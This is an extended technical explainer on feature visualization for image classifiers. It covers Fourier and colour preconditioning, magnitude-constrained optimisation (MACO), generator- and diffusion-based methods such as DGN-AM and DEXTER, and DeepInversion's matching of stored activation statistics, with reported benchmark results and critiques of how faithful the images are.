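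Most of the difference between optimising frequencies and optimising pixels comes from the weights. If they were all 1, plain gradient ascent would change every wave by $\eta g$, as it does when it adjusts pixels (up to a constant factor). Zhu and Cangelosi give a formula without weights, $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(a + bi)$, and write that it "inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts", but this doesn't follow from the algebra. Even with Adam, unweighted frequencies would all grow at about the same rate, which would give the image much more fine detail than a photograph has. If their images are smoother than pixel-based ones, the more likely cause is the random transformations or a weighting that the formula leaves out.

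Blurring the gradient is a special case of weighting frequencies. A blur that halves a wave's gradient has the same effect as giving that wave a weight of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$.

*Feature Visualization* suggests choosing coordinates in which natural images are decorrelated and whitened, so that no coordinate helps to predict another and all of them vary by the same amount. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so pixels are correlated. Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated if the correlation between a pixel and its neighbour is the same everywhere in the image, but they vary by different amounts and need rescaling. In photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so with weights of one over the frequency, equal changes in $z$ change each wave by an amount typical of photographs.

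Optimising pixels favours some images over others, just as optimising frequencies does, because the direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the distance between two images. *Feature Visualization* compares three measures: the ordinary distance between pixel values, the largest change to any single value, and the distance in decorrelated coordinates. Small steps in any of the three resulting directions raise the activation, but the largest-change measure produces more high frequencies than the ordinary distance, and the decorrelated measure produces fewer.

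### Decorrelating the colours

The Fourier transform removes correlations between positions, but not between colours. In most photographs, a pixel with a lot of red also has a lot of green and blue, because all three rise with brightness. *Feature Visualization* therefore measures the correlations between colours in the training set and uses a Cholesky decomposition to factor the resulting 3-by-3 covariance matrix as $C = LL^\top$, where $L$ is triangular. The optimiser adjusts three uncorrelated channels $u$, and the colours are $Lu$.

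By the same reasoning as for frequencies, plain gradient ascent now changes the colours by $\eta\, C g$. Suppose each colour has a variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.9. A gradient of $(1, 1, 1)$, towards more brightness, becomes $(2.8, 2.8, 2.8)$. A gradient of $(1, -1, 0)$, towards more red and less green, becomes $(0.1, -0.1, 0)$. Brightness therefore changes 28 times as fast as the contrast between red and green, and garish colours appear only if the gradient points towards them for many steps. Only six numbers in this method come from the training data, three variances and three covariances.

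### A faster search or a different picture?

Preconditioning doesn't change which images have the highest activation. But activation usually has many local maxima, and a change of coordinates can lead the search to a different one. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether its preconditioner only speeds up the search or also selects which maximum the search reaches.

There is some evidence that preconditioning only speeds up the optimisation, and some that it also changes the resulting image. With ordinary gradient ascent, images keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the method may just be very slow and might eventually produce the same result. But preconditioning seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even without any other regulariser, which suggests that it changes the result too. The preconditioned images look much better and develop faster, though *Feature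 Visualization* warns that a fair comparison is difficult because each version needs its own settings.

If preconditioning only speeds up optimisation, the smoothness of the final image reflects the network. But if it also affects which maximum the optimisation reaches, some of the smoothness comes from the researcher's assumption about natural images, as it would with a penalty. In practice it is safer to assume the latter, because runs stop after a few thousand steps, long before they converge. The image at that point depends on which frequencies changed fastest, even if preconditioning would not affect the converged result.

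### Where the method stops working

Like gradient blurring, preconditioning only delays the high frequencies. With Adam and the weights above, a wave of frequency 10 grows as much in 2,560 steps as a wave of frequency 1 does in 256, as long as the gradient keeps pointing towards a stronger wave.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) reports that this is a serious problem for modern networks. Fel and colleagues used the 2017 parameterisation to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, maximising a vision transformer's score for that class. They then compared the average Fourier magnitudes of these images with those of the ImageNet training photographs. The synthesised images had far more energy at high frequencies. The researchers didn't see this with older networks such as LeNet and VGG, and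 they found that adding more random transformations didn't make the method work on newer ones.

They conjecture that boosting the low frequencies may no longer work when a network is too deep, because high frequencies eventually come through. The comparison doesn't isolate depth, because a vision transformer differs from VGG in almost every aspect of its design, including how it cuts the image into patches. Still, the spectra show that the 2017 images for this transformer differ from photographs in a simple, measurable way, which suggests a simple remedy.

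### Fixing the magnitude

The remedy that Fel and colleagues propose is magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO). It replaces the preference for low frequencies with a hard constraint, by giving every wave the average strength it has in natural images and optimising only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}} \Big[ f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \, |\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

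Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of natural images, and $\tau$ is again a random transformation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of each image in a collection such as ImageNet and average the magnitudes. The result, $r$, can serve for every later visualization.
2. Choose a starting phase for every wave, and build the image $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$.
3. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the pixels. Then cut out a random crop, on average 25% of the image, and resize it.
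4. Run the network on the crop, and pass the gradient back to the pixels and from there to the phases.
5. Save the gradient on the pixels, update the phases, and return to building the image. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps of NAdam, a variant of Adam.
6. Average the saved gradients to get a transparency map.

The constraint halves the number of values to optimise and removes the penalty weight $\lambda$. It also fixes the image's overall contrast, because the sum of the squared magnitudes determines the sum of the squared pixel values. Optimisation can therefore only rearrange the image's existing detail, so it can't keep adding noise to raise the activation.

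MACO also keeps a form of preconditioning. The derivative with respect to a wave's phase is proportional to the wave's magnitude $r$, and so is the change in the image from a given change in phase. With plain gradient ascent, each wave would therefore change the image in proportion to its $r^2$. This would favour strong low-frequency waves as much as the weights did, except that no wave's magnitude can grow.

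Synthesised images also often contain repeated patterns and unimportant filler, which the transparency map is meant to hide. Backpropagation already computes the gradient on the pixels on its way to the phases, so saving it takes almost no extra computation. MACO averages these gradients over the run to find the areas that mattered most to the activation, then makes the other areas transparent. The idea resembles SmoothGrad, which explains predictions by averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image.

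### How MACO scores

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* and with direct optimisation of pixels, giving each of the older methods ten random transformations. They made 500 images per method, each for a different ImageNet class, on two vision transformers (FlexiViT and ViT) and one convolutional network (ResNetV2). They used three automatic scores:

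- **Plausibility** is the distance between a synthesised image and real images of the same class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. Lower is better.
- **FID** (Fréchet inception distance) compares the whole set of synthesised images with real ones, using features from another network, Inception v3. Lower is better.
- **Transferability** is the percentage of images that a different classifier assigns to the intended class. Higher is better. The table gives the mean over six classifiers.

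| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| | Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| | Pixels | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |
| Transferability | MACO | 81 | 64 | 91 |
| | Fourier | 40 | 40 | 38 |

MACO has the best score in every column. Its plausibility distance is 19% to 40% lower than the Fourier method's, but its FID is only 2% to 8% lower. An FID above 200 means the images are still very different from photographs. The Fourier method barely improves on pixels for FlexiViT, and its FID there is slightly worse.

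The plausibility and FID scores favour MACO partly by design, because both reward similarity to natural images and MACO starts with their average spectrum. Fel and colleagues left methods with learned image models out of the benchmark because such models would inevitably score well, and a weaker version of this objection applies to MACO. Transferability is more convincing evidence, because another classifier should be less likely to recognise noise that exploits one network's quirks. MACO beats the Fourier method on all 18 pairs of networks, from 48% against 37% (ViT images tested on MobileNet) to 90% against 20% (ResNetV2 images tested on VGG16). But an image that accurately showed a quirk of one network might transfer badly, so this score measures how recognisable the class is more than how faithful the image is.

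A further experiment on FlexiViT removed MACO's components one after another. These scores are on a different scale from those in the table, so they can only be compared with each other:

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
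| Fourier with transformations | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without its crops and noise, MACO does worse on both distances than the Fourier method with transformations. Compared with the Fourier method without transformations, it has a slightly better plausibility score and a slightly worse FID. Much of the improvement therefore depends on combining the magnitude constraint with very strong cropping. There is also a trade-off, because the versions that look least natural have the highest class scores.

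Fel and colleagues acknowledge that none of these scores shows that an image explains the network, though the results of their study with participants also favoured MACO. VITAL, a 2025 method that matches real activations, has since outscored MACO.

### What the constraint costs

MACO gives every image the same spectrum, the ImageNet average, whatever the unit responds to. That average falls between the spectra of photographs with little fine detail, such as calm water, and those with a lot, such as forests and fur.

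For a unit that responds to fine vertical stripes, the ideal image would put nearly all its energy into one frequency. MACO can't do this because it fixes the strength of each frequency. It can spread faint stripes across the image or align the phases of similar waves to gather stronger stripes in one patch. The energy in that band of frequencies stays the same, so confining the stripes to a quarter of the area roughly doubles their contrast. For a unit that responds to clear sky, the image must still contain an average amount of fine detail, which doesn't help activate the unit. The transparency map may hide some of this detail, but a viewer could still mistake the rest for part of what the unit detects.

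Fel and colleagues concede that an image may have to deviate from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, meaning something irrelevant that the network relies on, and that such an image would score worse on their metrics.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a case where the constraint seems to hurt. Its method starts from a real photograph instead of noise and changes it to strengthen a chosen feature. For MACO, the magnitudes came from that photograph rather than from the ImageNet average. MACO and the Fourier parameterisation both made meaningful changes to the photograph, but MACO's images were slightly noisier and had lower contrast. *Feature Accentuation* suggests that MACO is "over-constrained" in this setting. The experiments used InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), on which the 2017 recipe already works well, so MACO had little room to improve the results.

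Fel and colleagues fix the magnitude rather than the phase because, they say, people recognise objects by phase. They cite five works for this claim, but the title of one, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), calls rapid scene categorization "an amplitude-based process" (amplitude is another word for magnitude). Even if the claim holds for people, it may not hold for networks. Yıldırım reports that Chen and colleagues (2021) found that convolutional networks rely on amplitude more than people do.

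Yıldırım repeated the Oppenheim–Lim swap on two small networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. When he combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, the networks chose the class of the photograph that supplied the phases only about 14% of the time, where chance is 1%. The equivalent swap inside the networks' hidden layers produced that class 72% to 76% of the time. So these networks come to rely on something like phase, but the phase of the raw pixels isn't enough for them to recognise most images. They don't necessarily rely on magnitude instead, because a hybrid of two photographs may be too strange to classify. A closer test of MACO's assumption would replace each photograph's magnitudes with the ImageNet average and count how often a network still recognises it.

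### Later uses of MACO

MACO works on any unit with a gradient, including directions that combine many neurons. Fel and colleagues call these directions concepts. They used MACO to visualize concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a ResNet50, and published the images on a website alongside crops from real photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the thesis of MACO's first author, again presents the method as a way to visualize concepts. The images can also reveal general properties of a network. Images for a vision transformer contained "phantom objects", which Fel and colleagues took as a sign that the network ignores hue, probably because its training included random colour changes.

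Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to help explain predictions in words. Their method, TEXTER, finds the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction and makes a MACO image that maximises the sum of their activations. It then uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to find the phrases in a list that are closest to the image. To check the images, they ran 1,000 of them through the original classifiers. A ResNet-50 assigned 92% of them to the class it had originally predicted, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. When TEXTER used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, the transformer's figure rose to 99%, while the ResNet-50's fell to 83%. The generation process was the same each time, so the transformer's improvement came from the change of unit.

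*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, criticises this approach because an image may contain elements that played no part in the decision, and the words may then describe those elements. Their new method, FaithTrace, chooses phrases by measuring how much the class score rises when the network's activations move in the direction that corresponds to a phrase. By this measure, TEXTER's top phrase lowered the score in 27% of cases on a vision transformer and in 63% on DINO ViT-S/8, a transformer that learned its features without labels. The figures for an older method that describes the original photograph were 42% and 49%, so synthesising an image helped on the first network and hurt on the second. Part of the problem may be the matching of images to phrases, which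 both TEXTER and the older method depend on.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) used MACO to suppress a network's activations instead of increasing them. A common test of explanations replaces the pixels an explanation marks as important with an uninformative filler, such as black or grey, and measures how far the class score falls. But networks often make confident predictions even for an image made entirely of such a filler. Picard and colleagues therefore optimised the phases to bring the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. The resulting "empty" images varied greatly between networks. They removed information more effectively than the standard fillers and were closer to what the network had seen in training.

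MACO has also become a baseline for newer methods. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* tested it on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning. MACO averaged 1.92, while the paper's own method, which uses a generative image model, averaged 2.92 at similar levels of activation. The paper also reports that activation maximization often produced high-frequency artifacts. Its appendix expands the name MACO incorrectly and describes a method that optimises pixels, so the low rating may not apply to MACO as Fel and colleagues published it.

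## What does a generative image model add to the picture, and what does it obscure?

MACO gives every image the frequencies of an average photograph, but most images with those frequencies don't look like anything in particular. A generative image model is a much more detailed prior. It is trained on a large set of photographs to produce new images that resemble them, and a researcher can use it to confine the search to pictures with plausible objects, lighting and backgrounds. This gives the most realistic pictures in feature visualization, but anything in them may come from the generative model rather than the network under study.

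### Searching over codes

A generator takes in a list of numbers, called a code, and outputs an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used generators that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to reconstruct photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, the classifier in the "bell pepper" example. Training works like this:

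1. CaffeNet processes an ImageNet photograph, and its activations at one chosen layer become the code.
2. The generator turns the code into an image.
3. The generator's weights change so that the image comes closer to the photograph, both in its pixels and in the activations it produces in CaffeNet.
4. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from photographs, and the generator's weights also change to make this harder.

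Training a generator against a discriminator, the idea behind generative adversarial networks (GANs), produces sharper images than training it without one.

The visualization method, DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximization), freezes both the generator $G$ and the network under study and searches for a code $h$:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big( f(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2 \big)$$

The visualization is $G(h^*)$. At each step, the generator turns the code into an image, the network processes the image, and backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit to the pixels and on through the generator to the code. By the chain rule,

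$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h} = J^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

where $J$ contains the derivative of every pixel value with respect to every number in the code. The gradient on the pixels may still point towards noise, but multiplying by $J^\top$ keeps only the part that a change of code can produce. The codes that worked best come from CaffeNet's first fully connected layer and have 4,096 numbers, while a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587. Nearly all patterns of noise are therefore out of reach.

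Nguyen and colleagues used a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.005$) and limited each number in the code to a range calculated from the codes of real photographs, which improved the images substantially. They tried random settings for the penalty, step size and number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was, so choosing by activation would not have led them to the same settings.

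Generators trained on codes from convolutional layers typically produced repeated fragments, while those trained on codes from fully connected layers produced whole objects. This is probably because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small area, so the optimiser has to arrange the areas separately, whereas a number in a fully connected code can affect the whole picture.

Nguyen and colleagues then used the ImageNet generator on networks other than CaffeNet:

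| Network under study | Training data | Quality of the images |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | Best |
| AlexNet, almost the same design | 205 types of place (MIT Places) | Realistic, recognisable scenes |
| Heavily modified CaffeNet | Videos of 101 human actions | Decent, but less sharp |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | Worse than for CaffeNet |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Worse than for GoogLeNet |

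The generator worked well for networks trained on new kinds of photograph if they resembled CaffeNet, but poorly for different architectures, even ones trained on the same photographs as CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gradient may also weaken in deeper networks. Comparing networks with this method is therefore risky. If ResNet-50's image of a bird is vaguer than CaffeNet's, the cause may be a poor match between ResNet-50 and the generator.

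### Realism, class and noise

DGN-AM's penalty favours codes close to zero, although the codes of real photographs follow a much more complicated pattern. In a follow-up, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the penalty with a learned prior and gave activation maximization a probabilistic interpretation. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images, and $p(c \mid x)$ the classifier's probability for class $c$. By Bayes' rule, the natural images that belong to class $c$ have the distribution

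$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Climbing the gradient of that sum, with some random noise mixed in, gives a rule for how much to change the image at each step:

$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2 \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) + \epsilon_3 z$$

Here $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image, and $z$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise.

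The $\epsilon_1$ term makes the image more like a natural image of any kind. The $\epsilon_2$ term raises the classifier's confidence in the target class. The last term adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\epsilon_3$, so the process moves among likely images instead of settling on one.

Many older methods are special cases of this rule. Unconstrained activation maximization for a class sets $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ to zero, so nothing in it favours natural images. An L2 penalty on the pixels corresponds to a Gaussian prior, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density centred on zero is $-\lVert x \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. The gradient of this term pulls each pixel value towards zero in proportion to the value's size. Using this penalty amounts to assuming that natural images look like random noise around a uniform grey, which helps to explain why it removes so little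 noise. DGN-AM uses the same kind of Gaussian prior, but on codes.

There is no formula for a realistic $p(x)$. Nguyen and colleagues instead estimated its gradient with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove small amounts of noise. If $R(x)$ is the cleaned-up version of $x$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise used in training, then

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

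Cleaning an image moves it towards the kinds of image that were common in training, which is the direction the first term needs.

Applying an autoencoder to pixels didn't work well, because it modelled photographs poorly and the images changed slowly. Applying a separate autoencoder to the generator's input codes gave images about as good as DGN-AM's. In the best version, the generator was part of the autoencoder. It turned a code into an image, and CaffeNet's layers then encoded that image again. This version produced more varied and more realistic images than DGN-AM.

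The probabilistic interpretation fits the working method only loosely. Sampling correctly from $p(x \mid c)$ requires a fixed relation between the three multipliers, but Nguyen and colleagues got better results by tuning them separately. Their best version used $\epsilon_1 = 10^{-5}$, $\epsilon_2 = 1$ and $\epsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$, so it added almost no noise. They also found that a large $\epsilon_1$ made the images generic instead of specific to the class. The researcher therefore chooses the balance between the image model and the classifier, much like a penalty weight.

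The generator could draw some things outside its training categories, such as alleys and hotel rooms when it was used to visualise a network trained on places. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, the generator could draw a red car or a blue one to match the caption, but it drew "people" and "giraffe" poorly, and neither was among its training categories. Some images that scored well for a caption were unrecognisable, so even a learned prior didn't rule out images that fool the network.

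### Steering a diffusion model

More recent methods use diffusion models. Researchers build one by adding noise to photographs and training a network to remove it. The model then makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing some of it at each step. In text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides each step, so a researcher can steer the picture by optimising the prompt.

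Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, did this with a prompt that had adjustable vectors in place of some words. Gradient ascent changed these vectors until the resulting images activated the chosen unit. Backpropagating through hundreds of denoising steps would be very slow, so they used a faster variant that needs fewer than ten. They also drew new starting noise at every optimisation step so that the prompt would work for many images. Their images for the class "padlock" showed a wood pattern but no padlock, which suggests that the classifier relied on the wooden doors that padlocks often hang on.

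The optimised vectors don't correspond to actual words, so nobody can read the prompt. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, changed the method to search for real words:

1. A template such as "a picture of a" is followed by one or more blanks. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes it.
2. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed prompt in four denoising steps.
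3. The classifier under study processes the picture. The objective is the logarithm of the target class's probability or, for an internal unit, its activation.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier, Stable Diffusion and BERT to a single vector placed in front of the template. DEXTER adjusts only this vector, which changes the words that BERT chooses.

In early trials the gradient was too weak by the time it reached the vector, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a term that pushes BERT towards the words that have worked best so far. Finding a prompt takes about ten minutes per class.

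They tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 trained for robustness. For 15 classes, human annotators had judged the classifier's five most important features to be core, meaning part of the object. For the other 15, they had judged all five to be spurious, such as features of the background. Stable Diffusion drew 100 images from each prompt, and the score is the percentage that the classifier assigned to the target class:

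| Source of the prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

The class name is the most informative comparison, because a prompt like "tiger" contains no information about how this classifier works. On the core classes, the class name scores almost as well as DEXTER, so a high score on them mostly shows that Stable Diffusion can draw tigers and that the classifier recognises them. DEXTER's gain of about 20 points on the spurious classes is better evidence that its prompts reflect the classifier, although scores varied widely between classes.

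Carnemolla and colleagues also tested DEXTER on a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset built so that most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. DEXTER's words for landbirds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and its words for waterbirds were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", none of which names a bird. This is a good result because the correlation was known in advance, and a model that only drew typical birds would not have revealed it.

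A prompt can only express what words can describe, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that prompt-guided methods lose information for this reason. Its own method, EnergyDPS, uses the unit's activation $s(x)$ to guide the denoising steps directly. The aim is to sample images from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Of all distributions with a given average activation, this one is the closest to the distribution of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary natural images, and raising it favours images that activate the unit more. The logarithm of $q$ is $\log p(x) + \beta s(x)$ plus a constant, so these two terms serve the same purposes as the realism and class terms in Plug and Play Generative Networks.

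### Stripes and zebras

If a unit detected only stripes and the generator could draw only whole zebras, the search would find the zebra with the boldest stripes. The picture would also have legs, a mane and perhaps some grass, none of which affect the unit. Anyone looking at it would probably conclude that the unit detects zebras, and a unit that did detect zebras might produce much the same picture.

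The usual scores wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the unit's activation is high, the image looks like a photograph, and other classifiers would recognise a zebra. One of DEXTER's scores, CLIP-IQA, measures whether an image is closer to the phrase "Good photo" or "Bad photo". DEXTER gets 0.94, DiffExplainer 0.89 and DGN-AM 0.74, but these differences reflect the generators more than the network under study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* claims that its images are both interpretable and faithful, but it measures faithfulness by the average activation. In this report, an image is faithful if it reflects what the network itself uses, which the zebra image would not.

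A generator that can draw plain stripes may still mislead in the same way. Suppose the unit's activation is 5 for a sheet of stripes and 4 for a zebra, and the image model gives zebra pictures 1,000 times the probability of sheets of stripes. Under the formula for $q$, zebras outnumber stripes by $1000\,e^{-\beta}$ to 1. That is 368 to 1 when $\beta = 1$, and plain stripes become more common only when $\beta$ exceeds about 6.9. The researcher needs a larger $\beta$ to see a unit's preferred pattern when that pattern is less probable under the image model.

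*Feature Visualization* noted in 2017 that with a learned prior, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. Fel and colleagues called the two contributions "impossible to disentangle" and developed MACO partly to avoid the problem. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes the same objection to GANs and autoencoders, and matches the statistics of real activations instead. These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it, because MACO's average spectrum and VITAL's reference images also bring in information from outside the network.

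One reply is that a generator restricts the search to realistic inputs, which are the ones most users care about. If stripes only appear on zebras in the network's inputs, "zebra" is a good prediction of when the unit will be active, even though the unit is responding to the stripes. The prediction fails once someone gives the network a photograph of a striped shirt. One of the main reasons to learn what a unit detects is to predict how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs, so this reply only works for people who are confident that the inputs won't change.

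### Controls

Another reply is that "impossible" is too strong, because experiments can vary one part of the system while keeping the rest fixed. In one of several DGN-AM experiments that changed the network but kept the same generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, made up of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for one network, recoloured for another and blurred for the third. Images generated for the ordinary classes looked normal, while those for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or blurred detail.

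The generator therefore doesn't force every picture to look like an ordinary photograph. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the whole objects in DGN-AM's images reflect what the network has learned, not just the prior. This would settle whether CaffeNet has learned the shape of a bell pepper or only its shiny skin. But these networks had to tell intact objects from shuffled ones, so they had to learn how parts are arranged, which an ordinary classifier may not need to do.

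Comparing generators for different layers is closer to the test that the objection requires, because it changes the generator and keeps the network fixed. When Nguyen and colleagues visualized the same CaffeNet units, generators for convolutional codes produced repeated fragments, while those for fully connected codes produced whole objects. So the generator at least partly determines whether a whole object appears. The comparison is still limited, because all the generators learned from ImageNet photographs and CaffeNet activations and may share biases.

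*Plug & Play Generative Networks* has another example with a fixed network. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, DGN-AM's images were nearly all close-ups of one plant on a green background, much like the nine training photographs that most activated the class's unit. The paper's newer method gave views as varied as a random selection of cardoon photographs. Since both sets of images were for the same unit, the difference came entirely from how they were generated. Someone who saw only DGN-AM's images might think the unit responds strongly only to close-ups.

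When the generator and the network being visualized are trained on the same photographs, it can also be hard to tell which of them caused a flaw in the images. DGN-AM often failed to show a whole school bus or a whole tabby cat. Nguyen and colleagues found that only 2% of the training photographs of school buses and 3% of those of tabbies showed the object in a standard full view, compared with 31% for table lamps, which came out well. They concluded that the images reflect what the units have learned. But the generator was also trained on ImageNet, so it had few examples of whole school buses to learn from.

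Their images of a network at different stages of training avoid this difficulty. Early in training, images for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, but by about 300,000 training steps they had gradually changed to show the garment. The generator and the class were the same throughout, so the change must have come from the network. The comparison doesn't show whether every detail in the final image affects the network's response.

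Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether biases in BERT or Stable Diffusion affected DEXTER's results. They started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the average score was 76.8, compared with 75.4 without the misleading word. This shows that the search can recover from a bad start, but the experiment doesn't test for bias in Stable Diffusion, because the same version generated the images in both cases.

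The problem may be visible in their experiment with faces. They trained classifiers to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one of them on data in which most of the older people were women. DEXTER drew faces for the older class, and ChatGPT wrote a report based on captions of the pictures. The report correctly mentioned that most of the faces were female, but it also described a preference for lighter skin and youthful features, which the researchers hadn't introduced. That preference might be a real property of the classifier or might come from Stable Diffusion or ChatGPT.

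A more direct approach is to change one element of the picture and measure the network's response. Carnemolla and colleagues took the most prominent visual cue from DEXTER's report on each of the 30 ImageNet classes and added it to a prompt that otherwise contained only the class name. The average score rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. It rose for 20 classes, most of all for "miniskirt" (81 points), and stayed at 100% for seven. It fell for the other three, including by 17 points for "rifle" when "individuals in dark clothing" was added.

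In the zebra example, the equivalent test would be to paint over the legs and mane and check whether the activation changes. This only works for elements someone thinks to test, and changing a prompt is less precise than editing a picture. When Stable Diffusion adds people in dark clothing, it may also make the rifle smaller or hide part of it, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the clothing was irrelevant.

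## Can a picture be made to match real activations instead of maximising one?

Activation maximization rewards higher activation however unusual the image becomes, which is how Bladon and Bent got a picture with a predicted response four times that of a portrait. An alternative is to measure the activations that real images cause and search for an image that causes similar ones, so that too much activation counts as an error just as too little does. The target can come from statistics that some networks store during training, or from a set of reference images.

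### Statistics that the network already stores

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) is mainly about training networks rather than explaining them. The goal is to train a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher, without the teacher's training photographs, which may be private or too numerous to share. The paper's method, DeepInversion, synthesises substitutes for the photographs using only the teacher.

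DeepInversion relies on batch normalisation, a type of layer found in most convolutional networks of the period. During training, this layer takes the values of each channel across a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances, because the trained network may have to process a single image. A trained network therefore stores the typical mean and variance of each channel over the training set.

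DeepInversion starts from a batch of noise images and adds this term to the loss:

$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l - m_l \rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2 - v_l \rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the channel means and variances in layer $l$ for the synthesised batch, and $m_l$ and $v_l$ are the stored values. The optimiser minimises this term together with the classification error for the chosen classes, a total variation penalty and an L2 penalty.

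The new term made the students much more accurate. A ResNet-34 teacher classified the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset with 95.42% accuracy. Its student reached 29.98% when trained on images made without the term and 91.43% when trained on images made with it. On ImageNet, a student trained on only 140,000 synthesised images reached 73.8%, against 77.26% for its teacher. Other ImageNet classifiers also recognised images made with the term much more often. VGG-11 assigned 80.1% of those made from a ResNet-50 to the intended class, compared with 6.7% of images made without the term.

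These results show that the stored statistics contain a lot of information about the training data. They are weaker evidence that the images explain the network, because a student can learn from the teacher's outputs on an image even if the image means little to a person. Yin and colleagues also noticed that their images had similar colours and simple backgrounds, such as plain green for grass. This might reflect what the classifier had learned or come from starting every image from the same kind of noise. The style also changed with the optimiser's settings.

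Later work on data-free training has different priorities from feature visualization. *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* (2021), a survey, lists as a drawback that each image takes hundreds or thousands of gradient steps, which matters far more for 100,000 images than for one. It also describes MixMix, which matches the stored statistics of several networks at once so that the images suit many models. That would be unhelpful for someone who wants to understand one particular network.

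The stored statistics cover all classes together, so a single image may not be able to match them sensibly. Suppose a channel for dog fur averages 2.0 on photographs of dogs and 0 on everything else, and a tenth of the photographs show dogs. The stored mean is 0.2. To match that mean, a single image of a dog would need far too little fur, and a single image of a teapot would need some. A batch of ten images can match it with one normal dog and no fur in the other nine. When Görgün and colleagues reduced DeepInversion's batch from 64 images to one, the share of its ResNet50 images that CLIP recognised fell from 29.90% to 4.73%.

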